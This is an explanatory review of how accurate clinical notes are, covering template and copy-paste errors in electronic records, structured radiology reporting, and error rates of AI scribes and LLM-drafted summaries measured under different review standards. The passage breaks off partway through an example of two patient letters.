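*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared emergency notes with what doctors actually asked and examined. Observers followed nine licensed trainee doctors through 180 patient encounters in two US teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. They recorded audio and marked each step of the physical examination on a checklist. The doctors thought the study was about how they used their time, so they had little reason to document more carefully than usual. Twelve doctors took part at first, but three withdrew their data after learning the real purpose.

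The researchers checked the review of systems and the physical examination in each note. The review of systems lists symptoms that the doctor has asked about, grouped into 14 body systems such as the skin or the heart and circulation. The researchers counted a physical examination only if the text implied an action that an observer could see. "Lungs clear to auscultation" counted because it implies the use of a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not.

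| Part of the note | Systems documented | Confirmed by observation | Share confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom review | 1,961 | 755 | 38.5% |
| Symptom review, ignoring "all others negative" | 1,304 | 707 | 54.2% |
| Physical examination | 1,429 | 760 | 53.2% |

The lowest figure depends heavily on a stock sentence. In 97 of the 177 notes with a usable symptom review, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, or the equivalent. Berdahl and colleagues took this to mean that the doctor had asked about all 14 systems. By that count, the notes documented a median of 14 systems, while the recordings supported a median of five. When the researchers ignored the stock sentence, they could confirm just over half of the systems, about the same share as for the physical examination.

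Most of the unconfirmed examinations had little to do with the reason for the visit. For patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of those areas (5%), compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose or throat (82%). This pattern is consistent with doctors examining the relevant area and leaving a block of normal findings in place for the rest. Such text is less dangerous than an invented abdominal examination would be, but a later doctor could still take it as evidence that the patient's ears were normal that day.

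Berdahl and colleagues could not separate the effects of templates, checkboxes, copying and delays in writing the note, so the study does not prove that templates were responsible. All nine doctors came from one training programme. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, who could have missed a quick look at the throat, and observers were not present at every contact with a patient. Senior doctors signed the final notes and could add findings from their own examinations, which the observers did not follow. However, the researchers gave the doctors the benefit of the doubt when assigning symptoms to body systems.

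Human scribes helped write nearly all the notes at one hospital and none at the other, yet observers could confirm almost the same share of examinations with scribes (53.6%) as without (52.8%). US payment rules may have mattered more. Since 1995 they had linked payment to the content of the note, which gave doctors at both hospitals a reason to list more body systems.

### Checking notes against signs that never go away

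In *Comparison of accuracy of physical examination findings in initial progress notes*, Yadav, Kazanji and colleagues (2017) avoided the expense of observing doctors by choosing five diagnoses whose physical signs are always present. According to Fierce Healthcare, these were permanent atrial fibrillation (a lasting irregular heartbeat), aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve, which causes a murmur), intubation, amputation of a lower limb, and stroke with weakness on one side of the body. A note that records a regular heartbeat in a patient with permanent atrial fibrillation is wrong, even if nobody observed the examination.

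The researchers reviewed 500 first progress notes from Beaumont Hospital in Michigan, which moved from paper to electronic records on July 1, 2012.

| Expected sign in the note | Paper | Electronic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documented accurately | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Omitted | 41.2% | 17.6% |
| Documented inaccurately | 4.4% | 24.4% |

(The electronic figures add up to 100.4%, as published.)

Paper and electronic notes were accurate at nearly the same rate, but they contained different kinds of errors. Faulty paper notes usually left the sign out, and only about one in ten contained a false statement, compared with more than half of the faulty electronic notes. A false statement is often worse for the patient than an omission, because a doctor who reads "regular rhythm" has less reason to check the heartbeat than one who finds no mention of it.

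Yadav and colleagues suspected that macros (stored blocks of text), templates and copied notes contributed to the inaccuracies, but they did not measure how much each contributed. The electronic notes also came from the hospital's first year with the new system, when doctors were still learning to use it. The software cannot explain all the inaccuracies, since trainees had far fewer than senior doctors (5.3% against 17.3%).

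Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared notes with transcripts of 49 recorded visits to 11 clinicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs and found a similar mixture of unsupported statements and omissions. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers could not find in the transcript. Transcripts miss anything a clinician does in silence, but the researchers say they counted only information they expected to find there. They consider templates a likely contributor. The department's optional templates can insert generic examination findings as default text and automatically fill in lists of medications and test results from the record, all in the same note.

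Omissions were even more common. Only 15 of the 49 notes included the medical issues that the patient had raised. Psychosocial issues, such as trouble affording food, appeared in 92% of notes when the clinician raised them but in 45% when the patient did. Weiner and colleagues suggest that clinicians who rely too much on templates may leave out issues that the template does not cover. They did not test this, and clinicians may also forget a topic or consider it less important. Reviewers still gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, so a clinic that relies on overall ratings could miss these faults.

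The same paper cites an earlier study in which actors posed as patients and secretly recorded 105 visits to 36 doctors. The doctors' notes left out 455 findings and falsely documented 181, or about 1.7 false findings per visit. Because the actors followed scripts, the researchers knew what each patient would report, so their count is more dependable than one from real visits.

### Copied and imported text

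Copying text from an earlier note is related to template errors but distinct from them. A template's default text is written before the clinician sees the patient, whereas copied text may have been true of the patient when the earlier note was written. Imported text is a third kind, which software pulls from elsewhere in the record, and it is correct only if its source is correct and up to date.

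Henry's *Half of words in clinical notes copied, pasted from prior visits* describes an analysis of more than 104 million notes from the Penn Medicine hospitals and clinics between 2015 and 2020. Half of the text (50.1%) duplicated earlier text about the same patient, and the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Duplicated text is not necessarily wrong, since an account of an old operation stays true however often a doctor copies it. A template sentence that recurs in one patient's notes could also count as duplication. The researchers called copying a "rational response" to a system that scatters information across many separate documents, but the extra text makes errors harder to spot. Center for Health Journalism's *With electronic medical records, it’s little wheat and a lot of chaff* (2017) points out that a reader may not know whether a record of normal heart sounds comes from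 an examination or from the template that the doctor started with.

Errors in automatically filled text can have severe consequences. AHRQ PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, a case review from a US government patient-safety site, describes a 38-year-old man in hospital after a motorcycle crash. From day 5 to day 10, the software filled in his doctors' notes with the same examination from a previous note, including "moves all extremities". On day 9, a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs and that the team knew. He did not have another MRI scan until day 13. It showed a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord. Surgeons operated at once, but six months later he was still almost completely paralysed below the neck.

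The repeated sentence may not have caused the delay. The doctors may not have examined his legs, or the nurse's warning may have reached the wrong team. But anyone who relied on the doctors' notes would have thought he could move. In a less serious case from the same review, staff had copied a woman's medical history into her husband's record, which listed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years.

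The review recommends short blocks of text, such as one for a normal lung examination, that a doctor deliberately inserts one at a time, instead of a complete examination copied from an earlier note. A doctor who has to choose the lung text is more likely to have listened to the lungs, though the software doesn't ensure it. US payment rules have changed since Berdahl and colleagues collected their data. A longer list of body systems stopped increasing the payment for clinic visits in 2021, and more widely in 2023. Doctors' habits have changed more slowly, and notes in one leading record system kept getting longer after the 2021 change.

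### When templates reduce errors

Templates can also prevent omissions by reminding people what to write. *Adherence to Evidence‐Based Guidelines and Implications When Designing Electronic Documentation* compares records of urinary catheters in a hospital that had an electronic template with records in one that did not. With the template, staff recorded the insertion date for 54% of patients, compared with 35% without it. They recorded who inserted the catheter for 44% of patients with the template and 12% without it. Other differences between the hospitals may explain part of these gaps. Even with the template, only 11% of records gave a planned removal date, so including a heading does not guarantee that staff will fill it in.

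Most of the research is about structured reporting in radiology, which ranges from a list of headings to menus that build each sentence. Nobel, van Geel and Robben (2021), in *Structured reporting in radiology*, reviewed 63 articles on it. Most reported an improvement, often in completeness. However, hospitals usually introduced a template after experts had agreed on what a good report should contain, and that agreement may have caused much of the improvement. Sometimes the same experts then judged the reports. The benefit can also be uneven. In one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues found that a checklist for CT scans of the neck reduced the number of non-fracture findings that trainees missed, but not the number of fractures they missed.

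The only randomised study in the review, by Johnson and colleagues, compared free text with a point-and-click system for reporting brain MRI scans of patients with suspected stroke, and found no benefit from the system. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (2009) announced that the system had made reports worse. The paper itself, *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation* (2009), is more cautious and concludes only that nobody should assume that structure improves accuracy or completeness. Users most often complained that the system was slow and restricted what they could write. A system with better menus might have performed better, so the study is good evidence against this product but weak evidence against structured reporting in general.

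A 2012 study by Hawkins and colleagues at Cincinnati Children's Hospital found that prefilled reports alone changed neither the error rate nor the time radiologists spent dictating. The department then spent 18 months building a library of structured reports, according to a conference report by AuntMinnie. In a second study by Hawkins and colleagues, two radiologists checked 644 of the new reports against the recorded dictation and compared the results with those for 311 older reports. The share of reports with an error other than grammar fell from 33% to 26%, and the share in which leftover template text contradicted the radiologist's own findings fell from 3.9% to 0.8%.

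The older reports in the second study came from simpler templates, as their leftover text confirms, although Nobel and colleagues classify the study as a comparison with free text. The study therefore shows that a carefully built template can cause fewer default-text errors than a simpler one, but not that templates cause fewer errors than free dictation, which cannot contain leftover text. Some kind of error remained in 37% of the new reports, though about half of the errors were minor slips in grammar or punctuation.

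In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020) counted the words that senior radiologists changed in 78,625 reports by trainees in Basel, where templates had made some types of report much more uniform. The seniors changed an average of 0.2 words in the findings section in departments that used templates, many of them with prefilled normal findings, and 2.0 in departments that used ordinary prose. But templates did not affect how often the seniors changed "left", "right", "one" and "none", the four most frequently corrected words. In German, "one" and "none" are *eine* and *keine*, which speech recognition easily confuses.

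The tenfold difference probably exaggerates the benefit, because neuroradiologists changed 4.1 words per report while the other prose departments averaged between 0.5 and 1.1. More importantly, the researchers counted edits and not errors. If a trainee leaves a false "gallbladder normal" in a report and the senior radiologist also misses it, the error adds nothing to the count. A template that makes false statements look routine could therefore reduce edits without making reports more accurate.

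Faster review is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality*, supervisors spent 6.2 minutes on each structured report and 10.6 on each conventional one. They may have had less to correct, or they may have read familiar text less closely.

### Finding and correcting repeated errors

Suppose a clinic sends 500 diabetes letters a month, one patient in ten has an empty allergy field, and a faulty automatic template prints "No known allergies" for all of them. That makes 50 unsupported statements a month, or 600 a year. The damage can spread quickly, but the errors are easy to find, because a single query lists every affected letter:

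```
FIND letters
WHERE the text contains "No known allergies"
AND the allergy field was empty when the clinic sent the letter
```

Adding the missing branch to the rule fixes future letters, but the clinic still has to deal with the ones it has already sent. It can run the query only if it has kept both the letters and the data used to generate them, because someone may have filled in the allergy field since.

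One edit can also remove a bad default sentence from a shared fill-in template, but if clinicians have saved their own copies, someone has to find and edit each one. The false notes are harder to find, because "Ears normal" looks the same whether or not the doctor examined the ears. A search can find a false sentence only if something else in the record contradicts it, so it would miss an invented examination of healthy ears. A hospital could regularly use Yadav and colleagues' method to search for "regular rhythm" in the notes of patients with permanent atrial fibrillation, or for normal legs in the notes of patients who have lost a leg. It could also flag examinations that stay identical for several days while the nurses' notes change.

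## Errors language models make in clinical notes, and how to count them

A clinic can find a template's false sentence by searching for it, because the wording never changes. An LLM words every note differently, so someone has to compare each note with its source and decide which differences are errors. Fox and colleagues did this for three commercial AI scribes in August 2026. They also measured how much the result depended on their instructions to reviewers.

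### A test of three AI scribes

None of the 142 consultations involved real patients. Of these, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors playing the patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. In 30 of those 40, they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two of the scribes worked from audio. The third worked from transcripts, so mishearing cannot explain its errors. It wrote up each consultation in two formats. Together the scribes produced 565 notes.

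Claude Opus 5 then compared every note with its transcript 12 times. In each of 11 passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the other it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough for a second look. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each of these, with instructions to reject it if they could find any defensible reason to. GPT-5.4 settled their 812 disagreements. After this review, 618 possible errors remained, about one in ten of those reviewed.

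At least one of these confirmed errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The share varied widely with the type of material, from 43.4% for the British recordings to 13.5% for the scripts without planted details, so a different mix of consultations would have given a different overall figure. The 618 include repeats, because several passes could report the same mistake, but this does not affect the share of notes with errors. Fox and colleagues estimate that about 265 of the errors were distinct.

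Two doctors checked samples of the results without knowing what the models had decided. One, an author of the paper, upheld 20 of 21 errors the models had confirmed, and the other, an independent clinician, upheld 12 of 12. But the doctors also judged as genuine all 13 possible errors in the samples that the models had rated important and then rejected. The doctors may have tended to accept any error they were shown, which would make their approval of the confirmed errors weak evidence that those errors were real, or the models may have rejected many real errors, which would make 31.3% too low. Nobody checked the 7,780 possible errors that Claude Opus 5 had dropped before the review.

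### What the scribes got wrong

Fox and colleagues sorted most of the confirmed errors into 17 groups. The table shows the five largest and one smaller group that fitted none of the categories in earlier research.

| Error | Confirmed errors | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | 33 | The doctor prescribes up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note has one |
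| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient who gives his name as John Smith becomes "a 32-year-old woman" |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor suspects gastroenteritis, but the note contains only the advice |
| Invented date | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes August 9, 2026 |
| Examination during a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | A note of a telephone call describes a rash as if the doctor had seen it |
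| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | The note has "Thumb spica applied" after the doctor changed to a wrist brace |

The medicine errors include swapped drugs. One note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, instead of Cetraben, a skin moisturiser. The scribe worked from audio and the names sound alike, so speech recognition is a likely cause. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps.

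The telephone errors have a different cause. In the call about the rash, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The scribe still wrote a physical examination section and filled it with what the patient had described. A template's default text can also record an examination that never happened, but usually with stock normal findings. The scribe's version is more convincing because its details fit the patient. Two of the three scribes made this mistake. The researchers did not know how many of the 142 consultations were remote, so they could not calculate how often it happens.

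Scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. One note listed a heart tracing as done when the doctor had not yet booked it, and another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. In a similar case, a doctor proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, then immediately said "not a thumb spica" and chose a wrist brace. Two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied. All 11 confirmed errors involving a retracted treatment came from that one conversation, so they don't show that the mistake is common.

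All the missing diagnoses came from one scribe, which left them out in both of its formats. A hospital using another product might never see this error.

The test probably exaggerated the number of invented identities, because the scribes had no patient records. It probably also exaggerated the number of invented dates, because the scribes counted "yesterday" back from the day the researchers ran the test, whereas a scribe in a clinic would normally know the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities, 27.3% of notes contain a confirmed error, and excluding invented dates as well, 24.8% do. The 24.8% figure is more relevant to a hospital whose scribe is connected to its records, although access to records could also introduce new errors, such as details copied from an old entry.

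### How the review standard changes the count

A *review standard* defines what counts as an error. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "We'll repeat the blood tests in three months and check your potassium too", and the scribe writes "Repeat bloods in 3 months". One reviewer might reasonably accept this because "bloods" can include potassium, while another might reasonably count an omission because the next doctor may not know to order the test.

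Fox and colleagues tested how much this matters on 115 of their notes, which had 1,295 possible errors. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the same possible errors under two standards, with the same transcripts, notes and settings. Under the first standard, it had to reject anything that was a paraphrase, a reasonable clinical inference or clinically unimportant, and anything it was uncertain about. Under the second, it had to accept an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

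| Reviewer | Bar for counting an error | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | High | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Low | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of accepted errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. The results also depended on which model reviewed the notes. If GPT-5.5 had been the only reviewer, the main finding would have been that more than half of the notes contained an error.

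None of these figures is the true error rate. The low-bar figure may be inflated because Claude Opus 5 had also proposed the possible errors, so its judgments were not fully independent. But the two doctors accepted all 13 of the rejected errors they saw, which suggests that the low bar is closer to a doctor's standard than the high bar is.

Fox and colleagues report that a scribe vendor's research team found a similar effect. The team reviewed the same notes twice and flagged 35.2% under one standard, but 9.1% when it treated clinically reasonable inferences as supported. For the invented patient, "type 2 diabetes" would be an error under the first standard and acceptable under the second.

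The review standard also affects which errors seem most common. In the full test, the models confirmed 32.2% of possible dose errors and 24.6% of possible fabrications, but only 6.1% of possible omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, whereas an omission requires a judgement about what the note should contain. Of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined, the models had rejected 10 because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who does not find an allergy under "Allergies" might still call it missing.

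This helps explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the confirmed errors, compared with between 54% and 86% in three earlier studies. The targeted search for omissions produced 1,284 possible errors, of which the models confirmed 78. If they had confirmed these at the same rate as fabrications, they would have confirmed about 315, and omissions would have been the largest class of error.

Even the comparison between products depends on the review standard. Under the high bar, the share of possible errors that the reviewers accepted was four and a half times as high for one scribe as for another. Under the low bar, the ratio was only 1.2, and two scribes swapped places in the ranking. Error rates from separate studies therefore cannot rank two products, and a hospital has to run both on the same consultations under one standard. Reviewing is cheap, since the model calls for the whole test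 cost about $530, but playing the recordings takes as long as the consultations did. The hospital should also repeat the review, because Fox and colleagues ran theirs only once and do not know how much the count would vary between runs.

The authors disclose a commercial interest. They build tools for evaluating AI at a company called Composo, which benefits from a finding that error rates are hard to interpret without careful evaluation. However, they tested none of their own products, and they released their prompts and all 618 confirmed errors. They did not release the scribes' notes or name the products, so nobody else can check the results for each scribe.

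### From errors per sentence to errors per note

The unit of counting can change a result as much as the review standard can. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted sentences. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of consultations with actors, mostly from the British collection that Fox and colleagues used later. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, with two checking each one. They marked note sentences that the transcript did not support, and clinically relevant transcript sentences that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

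The doctors found fabrications or similar errors in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, or 1.47%, and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. These percentages sound low, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of an error, independently of the others, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

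1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ = 0.36.

The same calculation works for omissions, except that the relevant length is that of the transcript, which averaged about 110 sentences.

| Error | Rate per sentence | Average per note | Notes with at least one, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication, any | 1.47% of note sentences | 0.4 | 36% |
| Fabrication, major | 0.65% of note sentences | 0.2 | 18% |
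| Omission, any | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 3.8 | 98% |
| Omission, major | 0.58% of transcript sentences | 0.6 | 47% |

The 36% figure is probably too high, because it assumes that errors are independent, and a confusing conversation can cause several in one note. If fabrications always came in threes, only about 15% of notes would contain any. Even so, 36% is a better guide for a doctor than 1.47%.

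Asgari and colleagues emphasise that fabrications were more likely than omissions to be major (44% compared with 16.7%). But omissions were so much more common that major omissions still outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one.

Error counts also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. The researchers ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each. In one, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Those notes had 54 fabrications, more than a quarter of all the fabrications in the study, compared with nine in an earlier experiment without the extra step. After several rounds of changes to another prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to none, and three fabrications remained in 25 notes. However, the researchers tested each change on the same transcripts, so some of the improvement might not carry over to new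 patients.

The 450 notes also seem to include some that clinicians wrote and some that GPT-4 revised from a deliberately faulty draft, so the 1.47% is an average over many experiments and not the error rate of a product. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the scribe company whose prompts they were improving.

### What doctors, auditors and patients found

In a clinic, nobody has time to check every sentence against a recording. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked doctors at the University of California, Davis to judge drafts by an AI scribe from their own visits in July and August 2024. The scribe produced 7,545 notes, and the doctors rated 356 of them, typically about four hours after the visit.

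| Error | Notes affected |
| --- | --- |
| Omission of something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
| Real information used wrongly, such as a spouse's medicine listed as the patient's | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |

In 5.3% of the notes, the doctors found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One of the notes with the highest severity rating wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin. The same instruction could harm the invented patient, whose dose needs a review because their eGFR is falling.

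Doctors in the Davis pilot noticed omissions in 18% of notes, while the per-sentence rate in Asgari and colleagues' study implies at least one in nearly every note. The Davis doctors relied on memory and could report an omission if they thought of anything they would have written themselves. Asgari and colleagues' reviewers checked the transcript line by line and counted even minor details that were missing. The scribes and models also differed, but the methods alone could explain much of the gap. The pilot's doctors were volunteers, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for, so the 18% may not represent all the notes in the pilot.

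Auditors in Canada counted the products that made errors instead of the notes that contained them. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), from the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, examines how the province approved 20 scribes for doctors to buy. Each vendor produced notes from the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed them. Nine of the 20 scribes fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

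The 45% is the share of scribes that fabricated something, not the share of notes containing fabrications, and it would rise if each scribe were tested on more notes. If every note had a 26% chance of containing a fabrication, 45% of scribes would fabricate at least once in two notes (1 − 0.74² = 0.45), but 95% would do so in ten. For mental health details, if the six scribes that failed twice are among the 17 that failed at least once, then 23 of the 40 notes (58%) were incomplete.

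Those results may still be too favourable. The vendors produced the notes on their own premises, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best version. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but nobody watched them work. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score, and a vendor could get zero for it and still be approved. The approved list dates from April 2025, so the products have probably changed since the test.

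Patients' complaints are even less useful for estimating an error rate, but they can show how an error affects a person. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to respond. The poll covers attitudes, not errors, and people with a complaint were probably more likely to send an account. In one account, a patient who worked in healthcare noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Another patient thought the letter to their family doctor was more accurate than earlier ones.

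*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases from the watchdog. In one, a test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no damage of a kind that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient believed they had the damage. In another, the scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The English health service uses 27 scribes, so even many more such accounts would not show which products are safest.

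### Emergency summaries and imaging reports

Some widely quoted figures come from old models. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, gave the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo the doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco and asked for discharge summaries. Two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary. They found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. They found no errors in 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's.

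Fifteen of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations occurred because software had removed identifying details from the notes used in the experiment, and GPT-4 filled the gaps with guesses. These included the most dangerous hallucination, in which a patient with migraine received a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke". A hospital would give the model complete notes, so these errors would be rarer in practice. Others could still occur, such as the 11 cases in which GPT-4 invented follow-up appointments with specialists. Most errors were minor, with an average rating for potential harm of 0.57 out of 7.

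More recent models probably do better. In the 2025 Stanford trial of a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, doctors reported hallucinations in only 2% of discharge summaries. Part of the difference could come from how the summaries were reviewed, because the Stanford doctors gave feedback on summaries for their own patients, while Williams and colleagues' reviewers searched for errors section by section. Neither study tested one of the strongest models of December 2026. Fox and colleagues tested three scribes whose underlying models are unknown, so even the newest figures don't measure how well any particular current model writes notes.

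Research on imaging reports has the same problem with inconsistent counting. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies in which LLMs and related models wrote or drafted reports on X-rays, scans and other images. They had planned to combine the results statistically but found no two studies with comparable measurements of the same outcome. They judged 86 of the studies to be at high or serious risk of bias and none to be at low risk. In one large comparison, experts accepted 70.5% of AI reports on chest X-rays and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, so many of the radiologists' reports also failed to meet the experts' standard.

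### Comparison with notes written by people

A clinic cannot decide whether to use a scribe from the scribe's error rate alone, because doctors make errors too, as the secretly recorded visits by actors showed. Patients often found mistakes in their records even before scribes were common. Campbell (2025) reported in the Guardian that 23% of 1,800 adults surveyed in England that year had come across errors or missing details.

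Fox and colleagues had no notes written by people, so they could not answer the question with their test. Other researchers have compared notes written by people and by language models for the same or similar visits, with conflicting results.

| Comparison | Result for AI | Result for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97 recorded visits, scribe and physicians | Hallucinations in 31% of notes | Hallucinations in 20% |
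| 18 pairs of clinic notes, accuracy out of 5 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| The same 18 pairs, thoroughness out of 5 | 4.56 | 3.94 |
| Emergency handover notes, correctness out of 5 | 4.52 | 4.90 |

The visits in the first row come from Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, and the percentages come from Fox and colleagues' account of that paper. Palm and colleagues had ties to the scribe's vendor, which makes a result in favour of the physicians more believable. But the physicians were writing from recordings for a study, and might be less careful in a busy clinic. The reviewers found hallucinations in a fifth of the physicians' notes, so their standard was probably strict.

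The 18 pairs are from *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, published in January 2026. The scribe's notes scored higher overall (37.06 out of 40, against 34.6) because they were more thorough and better organised. They were also slightly less accurate, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the total. The handover notes come from *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), which tested an older system. The LLM's notes also scored lower for patient safety (4.06 against 4.50).

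Two larger comparisons had mixed results. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe's notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. In a 2026 study that Fox and colleagues cite, 30 raters compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 people had written for five standard cases. Without knowing who had written each note, they scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality.

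However, *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) reports that LLMs adapted to the task hallucinated less often than medical experts when both summarised existing text. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from consultation transcripts and found slightly more hallucinations in the clinicians' notes than in GPT-4's, but fewer omissions. This comparison is useful because both sets of notes went through the same review process. Their claim that GPT-4 achieved error rates below those of people is weaker because it relies on an earlier study with different reviewers, which found an average of one error and four omissions in each human note. GPT-4's notes had 2.2 to 3.4 omissions each with the two best prompts, but a change of reviewers could easily produce a difference of that size.

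Quality scores are a poor way to resolve the disagreement. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, pairs of ratings of the same 220 emergency notes had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The raters used the PDQI-9, a standard questionnaire for note quality that was also used to score the 18 pairs above. With agreement that low, a difference of two or three points on a few notes may reflect who rated them.

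The evidence does not show whether scribes generally make more or fewer errors than doctors. A clinic could get a more useful answer by recording a few dozen of its own visits, with patients' consent, and checking the scribe's notes and the doctors' own notes against the recordings by the same standard.

### Why the errors are hard to notice

An LLM writes false statements as fluently as true ones. "Beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026" looks more careful than "yesterday", so a reader may trust the invented date more than the patient's own words. "Demyelination" without the "null" looks like an ordinary entry. A doctor looking for awkward sentences or obvious nonsense would miss both errors.

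The errors also change from one note to the next, even for the same consultation, as in Kernberg and colleagues' repeated runs. A clinic that finds a false "No known allergies" in one note cannot assume that the scribe makes the same mistake for every patient whose allergies nobody discussed. Generating the note again might remove the false statement, but it might also add another.

Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the note shows that something is missing. If the invented patient mentions losing weight and the scribe leaves it out, the note still reads smoothly, so a doctor who reads only the note won't see anything to correct.

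Compulsory headings that allow "not recorded" make some omissions visible, but their wording matters. Asgari and colleagues produced notes with no major omissions using a prompt that included the instruction "Always document if drug allergies are present or not". If nobody discussed allergies, a model that follows this literally has to invent an answer. Headings also work only for items the developer thought of in advance, so a heading for allergies would not reveal that the weight loss was missing.

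## Writing for patients: plain language against exact meaning

Doctors can check an AI scribe's note against their memory of the visit, but patients usually have nothing to check a result letter against. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, 98% of patients were confident that they understood ChatGPT's summaries of brain and spine imaging reports. Radiologists thought that 83% of the summaries represented the original findings very or extremely well, but the patients had no way of knowing which ones the radiologists rated lower.

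Patients may also act on a letter's tone, for example when deciding whether to phone the clinic. Many read their results alone. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that US law gives patients immediate electronic access to their results, often before a doctor has explained anything. Sending patients the version written for doctors is not a safe alternative, because they often misunderstand it. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* cites an estimate that up to 78% of patients misunderstand key parts of their hospital care and discharge instructions.

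### Reading grades

Researchers usually measure plain language with a formula that estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The most common is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

The sentence "Your kidney function has fallen since May, so your doctor needs to review your metformin dose" has 16 words and 23 syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 7.6. Removing "so" and splitting the sentence in two lowers the grade to 4.6, but the patient then has to work out that the kidney result is the reason for the review. A false sentence, "Your kidneys are fine," has an even lower grade of 0.7.

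The readability formula does not measure meaning, and it is a poor guide even to how hard a word is. "Ptosis", the medical term for a drooping eyelid, counts as easier than "congratulations" because it has fewer syllables. A low grade therefore shows only that a letter has short words and sentences, and someone still has to test whether patients understand it.

### The same results in two letters

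Both letters below are invented, and both are for the invented patient. An automatic template might produce this:

> Your HbA1c, which shows your average blood sugar, is 8.1%. It was 7.4% in May. Your eGFR, which shows how well your kidneys work, is 52. It was 61 in May. We did not measure your potassium. Some of your results need attention. Please contact the clinic to discuss them.

An LLM with a short prompt asking for a friendly letter might write this:

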